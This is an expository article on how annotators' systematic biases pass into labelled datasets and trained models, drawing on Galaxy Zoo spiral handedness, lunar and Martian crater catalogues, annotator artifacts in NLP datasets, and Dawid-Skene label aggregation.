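Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback largely explains why the two kinds of experiment gave opposite results. When targets are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so feedback teaches people to say "yes" less often. Without feedback, people can only go by their own answers, and someone who has said "not blue" many times in a row may start to suspect they are saying it too often.

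Categories also seem to widen only when they are vague. In the blood-cell experiment, neither group's criterion changed significantly without feedback. Experiments on judging whether two photographs show the same face have had mixed results. People also become reluctant to report a target when they already know it is rare, so feedback is not the only cause of caution.

Annotators seldom get feedback, so the direction of any drift probably depends on the task. A person who labels comments as offensive or harmless is applying a vague category and may not know how many offensive comments to expect. As offensive comments become rarer, that person may start to label milder ones as offensive. By contrast, a radiologist who knows that cancer is rare is more likely to miss cases of it.

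### Galaxies that wind one way

Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sorted nearly 900,000 galaxies, offered a rare chance to measure a perceptual bias in a finished set of labels. For each spiral galaxy, volunteers chose between a clockwise and an anticlockwise button. Astronomers call these patterns Z-wise and S-wise because the arms curve like the middle of those letters. The direction we see depends on which side of the galaxy faces the earth, so the two patterns should be equally common if the universe has no preferred direction.

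Land and colleagues counted the galaxies for which one direction had won more than 80% of the votes, and found 18,471 S-wise and 17,100 Z-wise. If each galaxy's direction were a coin toss, the S-wise count would have a standard deviation of about 94. It was 686 above half the total, more than seven standard deviations. Raising the threshold to 95% increased the S-wise share from 51.9% to 53.5%.

Either the sky contained more S-wise spirals, or the volunteers favoured them. The researchers could find out which by showing mirror images, which turn every S-wise spiral into a Z-wise one. A real excess of S-wise spirals should have produced more Z-wise votes on the mirrored images, whereas a bias in the volunteers should still have produced more S-wise votes.

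It did stay ahead. S-wise votes made up 6.0% of all votes on the unmirrored images and Z-wise votes 5.5%. On the mirrored images, the shares were 5.9% and 5.6%. The researchers also counted how many galaxies in an effectively random sample passed the 80% threshold:

| | S-wise | Z-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Unmirrored images | 923 | 839 |
| Mirrored images, by their direction on the screen | 905 | 864 |
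| Galaxies that passed both times | 739 | 739 |

To pass both times, a galaxy had to receive over 80% of the votes once as an S-wise spiral and once as a Z-wise spiral, so neither direction had an advantage. The exact tie is partly luck, since the counts of two equally common kinds would typically differ by a few dozen in a sample this size. The test doesn't rule out a small real excess. Land and colleagues put its upper limit at 2.1% of spirals, with 95% confidence, whereas the original counts differed by 3.9%.

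The tendency to choose S-wise was spread across the whole population of users and was not due to a small group of volunteers. The researchers had also given more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority, but this did not significantly change the results. They could not identify the cause. People may find S-wise patterns easier to see, or something about the website may have encouraged them to click the S-wise button.

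### How the bias survived agreement

Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, examined the votes on 458,012 galaxies and found that volunteers hardly ever disagreed about whether a spiral was S-wise (anticlockwise) or Z-wise (clockwise). When some voted S-wise, the others nearly always voted for a smooth elliptical galaxy or a disc seen edge-on. The extra S-wise votes came from those two categories, not from Z-wise.

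Suppose 39 people vote on a faint S-wise spiral. If 32 see the arms and seven call it elliptical, it has 82% of the votes and enters the sample. If its mirror image gets 31 votes for Z-wise and eight for elliptical, it has 79% and is left out. A single vote made the difference, although nobody mistook the direction of either spiral. The sample then contains too many S-wise spirals, even though every galaxy in it is labelled correctly.

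More votes would not help, because they would only make the estimates of the two shares, 82% and 79%, more precise. Checking individual labels would not reveal the bias either, since the labels are correct.

Hayes and colleagues confirmed this explanation by replacing the volunteers with software, one step at a time. To judge direction, they used a program that traces spiral arms. When they mirrored the images, its answer reversed, as it should, for all but five of 29,250 galaxies. To identify spirals, they trained another program to predict the combined share of S-wise and Z-wise votes, using only measurements with no information about direction. When they used the same kind of program to predict direction from these measurements, it did no better than chance.

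| Who chose the spirals | Who judged the direction | S-wise | Z-wise | Imbalance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Volunteers | 32,016 | 30,619 | 5.6 |
| Volunteers | Program | 31,633 | 31,002 | 2.5 |
| Program | Volunteers | 29,979 | 30,184 | 0.8 |
| Program | Program | 30,103 | 30,060 | 0.2 |

The excess disappeared when a program chose the spirals, even when volunteers still judged their direction. The samples are about the same size, so the result is not just due to having fewer galaxies. When a program judged only the direction, the excess fell by more than half, which suggests that volunteers' judgments of direction may also have contributed.

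The S-wise excess appeared even among galaxies that almost nobody had called spiral. In signal detection terms, most direction votes on such galaxies are probably false alarms. This suggests that annotators had a lower criterion for voting S-wise, not just greater sensitivity to S-wise arms.

According to Hayes and colleagues, Longo and Shamir argued that the excess was a real feature of the sky. In *Detection of a Dipole in the Handedness of Spiral Galaxies*, Longo (2011) had five people classify galaxies from the same survey instead of relying on Galaxy Zoo's labels. A computer mirrored half of the images at random, which turns a preference for one direction into random error. His overall counts were nearly even, at 12,905 left-handed and 12,707 right-handed galaxies, but in one part of the sky he counted 3,322 to 2,890. He took this as strong evidence of a preferred axis in the universe.

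Because of the random mirroring, a bias like the volunteers' cannot easily explain Longo's result. But Land and colleagues, allowing for an overall bias, found no significant evidence of such an axis in more than twice as many galaxies.

### Correcting the galaxy labels

Land and colleagues corrected their sample by lowering the threshold for Z-wise galaxies from 80% to 78%, which brought the counts to 18,467 Z-wise and 18,471 S-wise. They called this "rather crude" because the bias could vary with a galaxy's size, brightness or distance. They had also chosen 78% to make the counts match, so the corrected sample couldn't be used to test whether the two directions are equally common, though it was still suitable for comparing different parts of the sky.

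Jia, Zhu and Pen (2022), in *Galaxy Spin Classification I*, found a way to train an unbiased model on the biased votes. Their neural network calculates two scores for each image, one for "Z-wise" and one for "not a spiral". It then scores the mirror image in the same way and uses the mirror image's Z-wise score as the original's S-wise score. It averages the two "not a spiral" scores and converts the three results into probabilities. Mirroring an image therefore always swaps the Z-wise and S-wise probabilities and leaves the "not a spiral" probability unchanged.

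The researchers trained this network on the volunteers' vote shares for about 121,000 galaxies and then applied it to the full set of 173,097. At a threshold of 50%, the volunteers' votes gave 37,022 S-wise and 35,068 Z-wise galaxies, an imbalance of 7.3 standard deviations. The network, using images from the same survey, classified 35,667 as S-wise and 35,327 as Z-wise, an imbalance of 1.3 standard deviations. Its imbalance was below 1.8 at all five thresholds the researchers tried.

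As in Li and Cai's analysis, the network avoided an error because it could not represent it. Here the error was applying a different standard to each direction. The closest the network can come to the votes is to apply an average of the two standards to both directions. Unlike the lowered threshold, this does not force the counts to be equal, so the network would find more S-wise spirals if the sky contained more of them.

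An unbiased model can still give a biased result if people chose the items. When Jia and colleagues applied the network to sharper images of the same galaxies from a newer survey, the S-wise excess returned at 3.6 standard deviations for the 50% threshold. They had left out some of the galaxies with few direction votes. Some of the omitted galaxies would have been recognisable spirals in the sharper images, and because of the volunteers' bias, more of them were probably Z-wise. In a separate catalogue of nearly two million galaxies, which they had not selected by votes, the imbalance was again below 1.8 standard deviations at every threshold.

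### Why most labels cannot be corrected this way

The correction works because a galaxy's mirror image has the opposite direction, so astronomers do not need to know the true direction of any particular galaxy. Mirroring also turns the kind of galaxy that volunteers favoured into the kind they neglected, so comparing their answers for the original and mirrored images reveals the bias.

Few tasks have a symmetry like this. A mirrored photograph of a diseased retina still shows a diseased retina. An annotator who overlooks a microaneurysm in the original will probably overlook it in the mirror image too, and a network that treats mirror images alike will learn to miss it in both. To copy the galaxy correction, a developer would need an operation that turned microaneurysms into dust and dust into microaneurysms, and doing that reliably would require already knowing how to tell them apart.

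Even for galaxies, the symmetry corrects only the difference between the two directions. It does not determine how strict their shared standard should be, so if the volunteers overlooked many faint spirals of both kinds, the network learned to overlook them too.

Developers have more options when a bias comes from how images are presented, because they know the right label does not depend on the presentation. They can shuffle the images separately for each annotator, swap the buttons halfway through, or hide which part of the sun an image shows. Shuffling and swapping make a systematic error closer to random, as Longo's mirrored images did. None of these changes would help an annotator who mistakes microaneurysms for dust, because they look like dust in any order.

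## How one annotator's habits reach a trained model

In crater mapping, an annotator's habit can reach a model and then a scientific result. Planetary scientists count craters to estimate the age of a surface, because older surfaces have had more time to collect them. A fresh crater has a sharp rim and a deep bowl. Later impacts, lava and debris can reduce it to a faint ring, so each annotator has to decide how faint a ring to count.

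Suppose that a region has 1,000 craters, 250 in each of four stages of wear, from fresh (stage 1) to almost erased (stage 4). Annotator A marks everything up to stage 3, and annotator B stops at stage 2. Both know the rules and apply their own criterion without a slip. The criterion then affects everything that follows:

1. A's labels contain 750 craters and B's contain 500. In both files, a crater the annotator rejected looks the same as bare ground.
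2. A model trained on A's labels learns to separate stage 3 from stage 4, and one trained on B's labels learns to separate stage 2 from stage 3. More labels from the same person make this boundary more precise but do not move it.
3. The developers test each model on a new region that the same annotator has marked, and both models get a perfect score.
4. Scientists run the models on a whole planet. A's model finds 50% more craters than B's, so the two models lead to different conclusions about the planet's age.

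The developers would notice the problem if they swapped the test labels. They usually report a detector's precision, which is the share of its detections that are in the reference catalogue, and its recall, or sensitivity, which is the share of the catalogue's craters that it finds. Against B's labels, A's model has a recall of 100% but a precision of 67%, because 250 of its 750 detections are craters that B skipped. Against A's labels, B's model has a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%.

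### Two catalogues by one person

Many crater detectors have been trained on the work of one planetary scientist, Stuart Robbins. *A new global database of Mars impact craters ≥1 km* (Robbins and Hynek, 2012) lists 384,343 craters on Mars. His lunar catalogue, described in *Moon Crater Database v1 Robbins* (Robbins, 2018), has about 1.3 million craters and is roughly complete down to a diameter of one or two kilometres. The total is over two million if smaller craters are included, according to *Multimodal-Multiresolution Foundation Model for Lunar Remote Sensing* (2026).

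Robbins seems to have done nearly all the marking himself. He is the only named author of the lunar catalogue, and the Mars catalogue came out of his doctoral thesis, *Planetary Surface Properties, Cratering Physics, and the Volcanic History of Mars*, which Hynek supervised. In a radio talk, *Mapping Martian Craters*, Robbins said he had spent five years "literally drawing circles" and had identified over 640,000 craters. In an article for his employer, the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), he writes that several of the large manual databases were "done by me". AGU's press release *Impact atlas catalogs over 635,000 Martian craters* (2012) credits "researchers" with the Mars count but says Robbins led the effort. The totals above 600,000 probably include many craters under one kilometre, although the press release describes them all as roughly that size or larger.

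Mapping the Moon's craters involved searching images and elevation maps several times and tracing each visible rim by hand. Software then fitted a circle and an ellipse to each tracing. At ten seconds a crater, two million craters would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years, not counting the repeated searches.

The catalogue's documentation describes the data as "accurate in the aggregate" and suggests that anyone studying only a few craters might do better to mark their own. It also explains that properly assessing completeness would require an independent catalogue that included even smaller craters. Robbins estimated completeness from the distribution of crater sizes and from a few areas where he had tried to mark every crater larger than about 100 metres. Those checks can reveal lapses of attention, but he would probably apply the same criterion to a worn crater in the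 check areas as everywhere else.

### Eight experts on the same images

Robbins had already measured how much crater experts differ. For *The variability of crater identification among expert and community crater analysts*, Robbins, Antonenko and colleagues (2014) had eight professionals, including Robbins, mark craters in the same two images of the Moon. Their experience ranged from six to fifty years. One image was a close-up of the Apollo 15 landing site, which lies on a mare, or dark lava plain. The other showed both a mare and the older, rougher highlands. The experts worked alone with their usual software. When several asked for guidance on ambiguous features, Robbins repeated the original instruction to mark whatever they would normally identify as a crater.

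Their counts differed by up to about 45% in either direction. The typical spread depended on the terrain and on the size of the craters:

| Terrain | Diameter of craters | Typical spread around the mean count |
|---|---|---|
| Mare, wide view | About 10 pixels | 13% |
| Apollo 15 site, close-up | 18 pixels or more | 21% |
| Apollo 15 site, close-up | 100 pixels or more | 32% |
| Highlands, wide view | 5 to 100 pixels | 35–40% |

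At the Apollo 15 site, experts agreed least on the largest craters, probably because there were few of them and many were badly worn. The highlands were difficult at every crater size. The experts recognized this, and several said that elevation data would have helped.

Two of the experts marked the close-up again with other software, bringing the total to eleven sets of markings. Together the sets included 1,375 features, of which 889 appeared in at least five sets and only 450 in all eleven. These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the experts had been asked to mark craters at least 18 pixels wide but also marked smaller ones, down to different sizes.

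The experts' techniques differed too, but the choice of software usually mattered less than the rules they set for themselves. Robbins got nearly the same results with two programs. Irene Antonenko used three, and marked fewer medium-sized craters with one of them. She later thought she had decided to leave out heavily worn craters while using that program, but to include them with the others. Kelsi Singer also left out heavily worn craters, and in the highlands she marked about half as many as the consensus. Clark Chapman marked the most there, 64% more than Robbins, who marked the second most.

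One program for marking craters gave its users a habit. To mark a crater, the user dragged a circle outwards from its centre. The circle stayed red until it was 18 pixels wide, then turned green, and the program discarded red circles. Once users had started drawing a circle, they tended to stretch it until it turned green. Robbins and Antonenko, who ran the project that used the program, occasionally caught themselves doing this despite knowing about the effect.

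### Detectors trained on strict and liberal labels

In *Automated Crater Detection from Co-registered Optical Images, Elevation Maps and Slope Maps*, Tewari, Verma and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of neural network on two sets of labels for the same part of the Moon. One was Robbins's catalogue, which they describe as liberal. The other, Head-LROC, combines two stricter catalogues by other researchers, one of craters 5 to 20 kilometres across and one of larger craters. In the test region, Robbins had marked 30,260 craters at least 5 kilometres wide, while Head-LROC listed 9,562.

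They tested each detector against both catalogues:

| Detector trained on | Tested against | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict catalogue | Strict catalogue | 61.8% | 94.3% |
| Strict catalogue | Robbins | 93.2% | 44.9% |
| Robbins | Robbins | 78.4% | 75.4% |
| Robbins | Strict catalogue | 31.5% | 95.8% |

The first two rows describe the same detections on the same images. Scored against the strict catalogue, the detector seems to find nearly every crater but raise many false alarms. Scored against Robbins's, it raises few false alarms but misses more than half the craters.

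The percentages imply that this detector marked about 14,600 craters in the test region. Around 5,600 of these were missing from the strict catalogue, so they counted as false positives. But Robbins had marked all but about 1,000 of the 14,600, so at least 4,600 of the supposed false positives were features he considered craters. The precision of DeepMoon, an earlier detector, similarly rose from 63% against the strict catalogue to 93% against Robbins's.

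By the same calculation, the detector trained on Robbins's labels marked about 29,100 craters, twice as many as the detector trained on the strict labels. Robbins had marked about three times as many craters as the strict catalogue listed, so the detectors differed in the same direction as their training labels, but by less.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Tewari and colleagues adjusted the network's settings separately for each catalogue. Robbins had also worked from sharper images than the detectors received, so some of his craters may not have been visible in the detectors' images. This difference in sharpness helps explain the lower recall against his catalogue, but not why a detector trained on his labels marked twice as many craters in the same images.

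Neither catalogue is conclusive about which features are real. Tewari and colleagues found places where Robbins had marked a crater but they could see only flat ground, in one case in images with a resolution of 5 metres per pixel. Their detector also marked features that Robbins had not, although these looked just like others he had marked, and they could not tell whether these were new craters or mistakes. They recommended adding a crater to the strict catalogue when both the strict detector and Robbins had marked it. Agreement between the two is better evidence than either alone because it draws on different people's judgment, but this method would still miss any worn craters that the strict detector had learned to ignore.

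### From counts to ages

To date a surface, scientists count the craters above a given size in a known area. They then compare the crater density with a curve that relates density to age, calibrated at sites with rocks of known age. If craters form at a steady rate, a surface with twice the density is twice as old. On the Moon's oldest surfaces, a large difference in density corresponds to a small difference in age, because impacts were much more frequent early in the Moon's history.

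Robbins and colleagues worked out what their eight experts' counts would mean for the ages of the terrain they had marked:

| Terrain | Craters counted | Highest count divided by lowest | Range of ages, in billions of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | 1 km or more | 4.5 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| Mare, wide view | 1 km or more | 2.6 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Apollo 15 site | 150 m or more | 2.3 | 1.5 to 3.2 |

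Robbins and colleagues had not designed the study to date the surfaces, and had not removed secondary craters, which form when debris from a larger impact lands. Many of the ages calculated from the experts' counts also had wide error bars, because some of the counts were small. Those error bars cover only random variation in how many impacts hit the area, not the differences between analysts, so the team concluded that published uncertainties are almost always too small. They recommended an uncertainty of at least 20% for an absolute age, and more than 35% on difficult terrain such as the highlands.

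A detector does not remove this uncertainty, even though it always gives the same count for the same image. A scientist who replaced the strict detector with the one trained on Robbins's labels would count twice as many large craters in the same images.

### A detector at human level

A detector's developers can avoid the most flattering kind of test by using a catalogue that somebody else made. Lee and Hogan (2020), in *Automated crater detection with human level performance*, trained a detector on Robbins and Hynek's catalogue of Mars and tested it against a different one, by Salamunićcar and colleagues. They also scored Robbins and Hynek's catalogue in the same way, as if it were the output of a program. For craters over 3 kilometres wide, the results were:

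| Source of the markings | Craters marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 57,444 | 87% | 80% |
| Robbins and Hynek | 79,528 | 72% | 93% |

The detector and the human catalogue agreed with the third source about equally well overall, which is what Lee and Hogan meant by human level. This comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a perfect detector could score below human level if it found many worn craters that Salamunićcar and colleagues had left out.

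The detector marked fewer craters than the catalogue it was trained on, which shows that a model does not always copy its annotator's criterion. Lee and Hogan had added post-processing to remove doubtful detections, and the detector was poor at finding shallow and worn craters. It was twice as likely to miss craters in the most degraded class as those in the next most degraded.

About 7,000 of its detections were missing from the test catalogue. Lee and Hogan showed five of these as examples, and Robbins and Hynek had marked three of the five. Many of the others were implausible, such as curved landforms, so we can't assume that most false positives are craters the annotator skipped. Estimating how many are requires checking a sample. In a later paper, *Comparison of automated crater catalogs for Mars*, Lee (2023) recommended validating detectors against independent networks once the detectors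 go beyond what people can practically check. Two networks trained on the same catalogue would not be independent in this respect, because both could have inherited the same annotator's criterion.

### Newer detectors and the same labels

Robbins's labels are still widely used. In September 2026, Patil, Nyirjesy and colleagues released *SomBench*, a 42.5-terabyte collection of lunar data for training and comparing models. Its main source of crater labels is Robbins's catalogue. They split the Moon into separate training and test regions so that a model can't score well by memorising places. But Robbins marked the craters in both, so a model that has learned his criterion for marking craters will do well on the test.

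*Multimodal-Multiresolution Foundation Model for Lunar Remote Sensing* also uses Robbins's catalogue, and adds a new set of 97,104 craters that people marked by hand at six sites. The new set comes from much sharper images of small areas, so most of its craters are too small for Robbins's catalogue, and it is little help in checking his larger ones.

In the most thorough recent test, which SwRI (2026) reported in July, Robbins and Rachael Hoover scored eight AI-made lunar crater catalogues against Robbins's own. They counted a detection as correct only if its position and size were about as accurate as a human analyst's would be. Nearly all the catalogues with published scores did worse than their developers had reported, some by more than a factor of ten. The results also varied with crater size, so a catalogue with a good overall score could be unreliable at the sizes a particular study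 needed.

The test penalises detectors for finding craters that Robbins skipped, which may have lowered some scores. But many of the faults Robbins describes, such as duplicated craters and circles of the wrong size, would be faults by any annotator's standard. Other experts could fairly separate detector errors from disagreements with Robbins by reviewing a random sample of the unmatched detections without knowing whether each came from a person or a program.

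### When annotators write the questions

The same problem arises with language data, where annotators often write the items as well as the labels. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three datasets that crowd workers wrote to test language understanding. For OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions based on scientific facts. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions that connected everyday concepts. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

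An annotator's writing habits can reveal the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. If one annotator usually makes the correct option the longest, a model can learn to pick the longest option and score well on that annotator's other questions without using any science. If the test set includes questions by the same annotator, the developers will mistake those correct answers for evidence that the model has learned science.

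Geva and colleagues first tested whether it helped a model to know who had written each example. They trained a language model called BERT on each dataset twice, once with the examples alone and once with a code for the annotator added to each example:

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
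| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The code should have made no difference if the answers depended only on the questions. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be due to chance, but the other two gains were statistically significant.

A model in ordinary use doesn't receive such a code, so the researchers checked whether it could identify the annotator from the text. For CommonsenseQA, it recognised the five most productive annotators with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) For OpenBookQA, it scored 0.8 on one worker who had written 24% of the dataset. It did much worse on MNLI, where no score was above 0.5.

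The researchers then trained models without any examples from certain annotators and tested them on those annotators' examples. For comparison, they tested models on random samples of the same size. With OpenBookQA, they did this for five groups, each made up of five less productive annotators, and accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on the random sample every time. Each group had only about 45 to 130 questions, but five large drops out of five are unlikely to be chance. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was lower for two of the five groups and higher for three, but it varied so much between runs that we can conclude little from the results. On MNLI, the largest drop was about 5 points.

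Geva and colleagues tested whether questions from an annotator held out of the training set were simply harder. They moved between 10% and 30% of that annotator's examples into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were just hard, adding a few of them should have made little difference, but on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the annotator's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all of the most productive annotators. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed.

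The model apparently needed to learn the annotator's habits. Some of the gain could also have come from the subject matter, if a worker wrote several questions about related concepts. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was less affected because it had far more examples and relied less on a few workers.

### A partial replication

The habits of Geva's annotators shaped the questions as well as the answers. *You Are What You Annotate* by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) is the best follow-up on annotators who only label existing text. They trained models on eight datasets of human judgments about things like emotion, humour and hate speech to predict the label a particular person had given. Giving the models the annotator's identity significantly improved the predictions on six of the eight datasets.

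Whether knowing annotators' identities improved the model's accuracy depended on how the model received them. When Deng and colleagues added a code for the annotator to the text, much as Geva had done, accuracy fell, for instance from 75.1% to 64.8% on one hate-speech dataset. Giving the model a set of adjustable numbers for each annotator, which it learned during training along with its other parameters, helped. On a dataset of emotions, where 82 annotators supplied over 2,000 labels each on average, this raised accuracy from 63.0% to 70.0%.

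These results support Geva's claim that annotators have stable habits a model can learn. They do not replicate the more important finding about new annotators, because Deng and colleagues deliberately used the same annotators for training and testing. They were also predicting personal opinions, so some of the habits their models learned were real differences in taste, not errors.

### Holding out annotators

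Developers usually divide their data at random, which puts items from each annotator in both the training set and the test set. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on people who contributed nothing to the training set. The basic procedure needs only a record of who labelled each item:

1. Set aside all the items from some annotators, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the items set aside.
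2. Train and test again with a random division of the same size.
3. If the first score is lower, move a few of the held-out annotators' items into the training set and see whether the gap closes.

One annotator's items may be unusually easy or hard, so developers should hold out several annotators in turn. In Geva's data, holding out one productive OpenBookQA worker lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and holding out another raised it by 8.2.

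If one person labelled everything, as with a crater catalogue, the developer can't hold out one annotator's labels for testing. The developer must hire a second annotator to label a test sample, and that annotator must not see the first one's labels. Suppose A and B both label 1,000 new photographs as "disease" or "no disease" and disagree on 100. A model trained on A's other labels must agree with exactly one of them on each of those 100. If it agrees with A on 90, either it has copied A's habits, or A is usually right and the model has learned the task.

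To tell these apart, the developer can train a second model on B's labels. If it agrees with B on 90 of the same photographs, the two models disagree on at least 80, each matching its own annotator. At least one model has therefore learned its annotator's errors. Tewari's detectors showed this pattern. The detector trained on the strict catalogue had an F1 of 0.75 against that catalogue and 0.61 against Robbins's, while the one trained on Robbins's labels had 0.77 against his and 0.47 against the strict catalogue.

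The test can find only habits that differ between annotators. The volunteers who favoured anticlockwise galaxies did so as a group, so a model trained on half of them would have passed a test on the other half. A low score also does not show whose labels are wrong, because the new annotator may be the less accurate one.

### Correcting a consistent bias

Some researchers might still prefer one annotator to several, on the grounds that one person's bias is at least consistent. Suppose two plains have 1,000 and 500 craters, and one annotator marks 80% of the craters on both. The counts will be 800 and 400, so the first plain still has twice as many, and anyone who has measured the 80% rate can divide by it to recover the true totals. If a stricter annotator who marks only 50% had counted the first plain, the counts would be 500 and 400, and most of the difference would have disappeared.

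Robbins and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that small differences between areas may be real when the same analyst has counted both, even though the absolute ages are uncertain. Robbins's nearly identical results with two programs suggest that an experienced annotator can be very consistent. But Antonenko's criterion changed with the software, and researchers who compared crater counts in 1970 warned that a person's judgment could vary from hour to hour.

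A larger difficulty is that a consistent annotator's bias can still vary with the terrain. Suppose someone marks 90% of the craters on a smooth mare but only 60% in the highlands. True counts of 1,000 and 3,000 become 900 and 1,800, so the highlands seem to have twice as many craters as the mare instead of three times as many. Robbins's own results show how this could happen. His count for the Apollo 15 site was close to the experts' median, but in the highlands he marked more craters than anyone except Chapman. Correcting his counts, or those of a model trained on them, would require a separate factor for each kind of terrain and probably for each range of crater sizes.

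Correcting a total also does not identify the missing craters. This matters for spacecraft that navigate by matching craters in a camera image with those in a catalogue. *AI-Enabled Crater-Based Navigation for Lunar Mapping* (2025) uses Robbins's catalogue as the ground truth for this task, while noting that some craters in an image will have no entry. The researchers did correct a different systematic error. The catalogue's coordinates treat the Moon as a perfect sphere, which put the predicted rims slightly out of place in the images. The researchers used an elevation map to find the height of each crater's rim and adjusted the crater's position to match. They had no comparable source for the craters that Robbins had left out.

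## What pooling several annotators removes and what it hides

Readers cannot tell from one annotator's labels what that annotator habitually leaves out, so many projects have several people label each item and keep the most common answer. This works well when the annotators' mistakes are unrelated. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such annotators, it is right 94.2% of the time.

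Voting helps only if each annotator is right more often than wrong:

| Accuracy of each annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 15.4% |

For example, annotators who are usually right may be wrong more than half the time on eyes with a single faint microaneurysm, so adding more annotators would make the majority vote less accurate on those eyes.

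The table also assumes that the annotators err independently. If they all make the same mistakes on the same items, the majority is right 80% of the time whether there are three annotators or 300. Most real groups are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that 10% of the items fool everybody, that the annotators err independently on the rest, and that each is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote would then be right 86.9% of the time with three annotators and 89.0% with five, but it could not exceed 90% with any number.

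### Estimating each annotator's errors

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. It would be better to give the careful one more weight, but measuring accuracy seems to require the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both the accuracies and the true labels from the annotators' answers alone. They had patient records in mind, but their method is now common in machine learning. As *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes it, the method has four steps:

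1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each annotator's confusion matrix and how common each class is.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of each class for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

Suppose that three annotators label 100 retinal photographs. The last column of the table shows the result of one round:

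| Photographs | A | B | C | Majority | Probability of disease after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | disease | disease | disease | disease | 99% |
| 7 | disease | disease | healthy | disease | 94% |
| 7 | disease | healthy | disease | disease | 94% |
| 2 | healthy | disease | disease | disease | 33% |
| 2 | disease | healthy | healthy | healthy | 60% |
| 12 | healthy | disease | healthy | healthy | 4% |
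| 12 | healthy | healthy | disease | healthy | 4% |
| 54 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy | under 1% |

The majority labels 20 photographs "disease" and 80 "healthy". A agrees with the majority on 18 of the 20 and 78 of the 80, so A's estimated sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.975. B and C each agree with the majority on 13 of the 20 and 68 of the 80, so their estimated sensitivity is 0.65 and specificity is 0.85.

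Now consider the two photographs that only A labelled "disease". If such an eye is diseased, A was right and both B and C missed it. The probability of this combination is the share of diseased eyes multiplied by the probability of each annotator's answer:

0.20 × 0.90 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.02205.

If the eye is healthy, A raised a false alarm and the other two were right:

0.80 × 0.025 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.01445.

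The probability of disease is therefore 0.02205 / (0.02205 + 0.01445), or about 60%. The vote was two to one for "healthy", but the method now rates "disease" as more likely because A's estimated accuracy is higher than B's or C's. For the same reason, it rates "healthy" as more likely on the two photographs where B and C outvoted A. In the next round, each photograph with a 60% probability of disease counts as 0.6 of a diseased eye and 0.4 of a healthy one, and A's estimated accuracy rises slightly.

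In general, if πₖ is the share of items in class k, and Cⱼ(k, ℓⱼ) is the probability that annotator j gives the label ℓⱼ to an item of class k, then

P(class k, given the labels) ∝ πₖ × C₁(k, ℓ₁) × C₂(k, ℓ₂) × C₃(k, ℓ₃) × …

Dawid and Skene called the procedure a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that best fit the labels. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) speeds it up by assigning each item to its most likely class after every round instead of keeping a probability for each class.

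The method can work well. In *BayesPath* (2026), a program labelled the organ shown in slides of human tissue, using several views of each slide. A variant of the method that began with a separate estimate for each slide identified the program's main mistakes without the correct answers, including its tendency to read heart as muscle. The researchers confirmed this by comparing the estimates with the program's true errors.

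But the method needs at least three annotators unless it has some other source of information. With two annotators and two classes, the labels supply three independent numbers, while the model has five unknowns: how common the disease is, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each annotator. Many combinations of values therefore fit the labels equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from just two language models, and anchored the estimates by starting from 400 items that people had labelled.

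### A shared bias looks like accuracy

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the annotators err independently given the true class. Among diseased eyes, for example, B must be no more likely to miss a lesion when A misses it. Faint lesions violate this assumption because they are hard for everyone to see. *ExeCRE* (2026) makes the same assumption about computer programs, whose outputs it compares to estimate how reliable each program is. If one language model wrote all the programs, they may well share a bug.

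When annotators share a bias, the method can reward it. Suppose that 20 of 100 eyes are diseased, and that 20 of the healthy ones have a speck of dust in the photograph. A labels every eye correctly. B and C, who trained together, mistake the dust for a lesion but are otherwise right:

| Photographs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 diseased | disease | disease | disease |
| 20 healthy, with dust | healthy | disease | disease |
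| 60 healthy, without dust | healthy | healthy | healthy |

The majority labels 40 eyes "disease". Measured against these labels, B and C are perfect, and A has missed half of the cases. When the method recalculates the labels, it gives the 20 dusty photographs a probability of 1 of showing disease, because B and C appear perfect and both labeled them "disease". Further rounds change nothing, and the method ends up rating A, the only annotator who was always right, as the least reliable.

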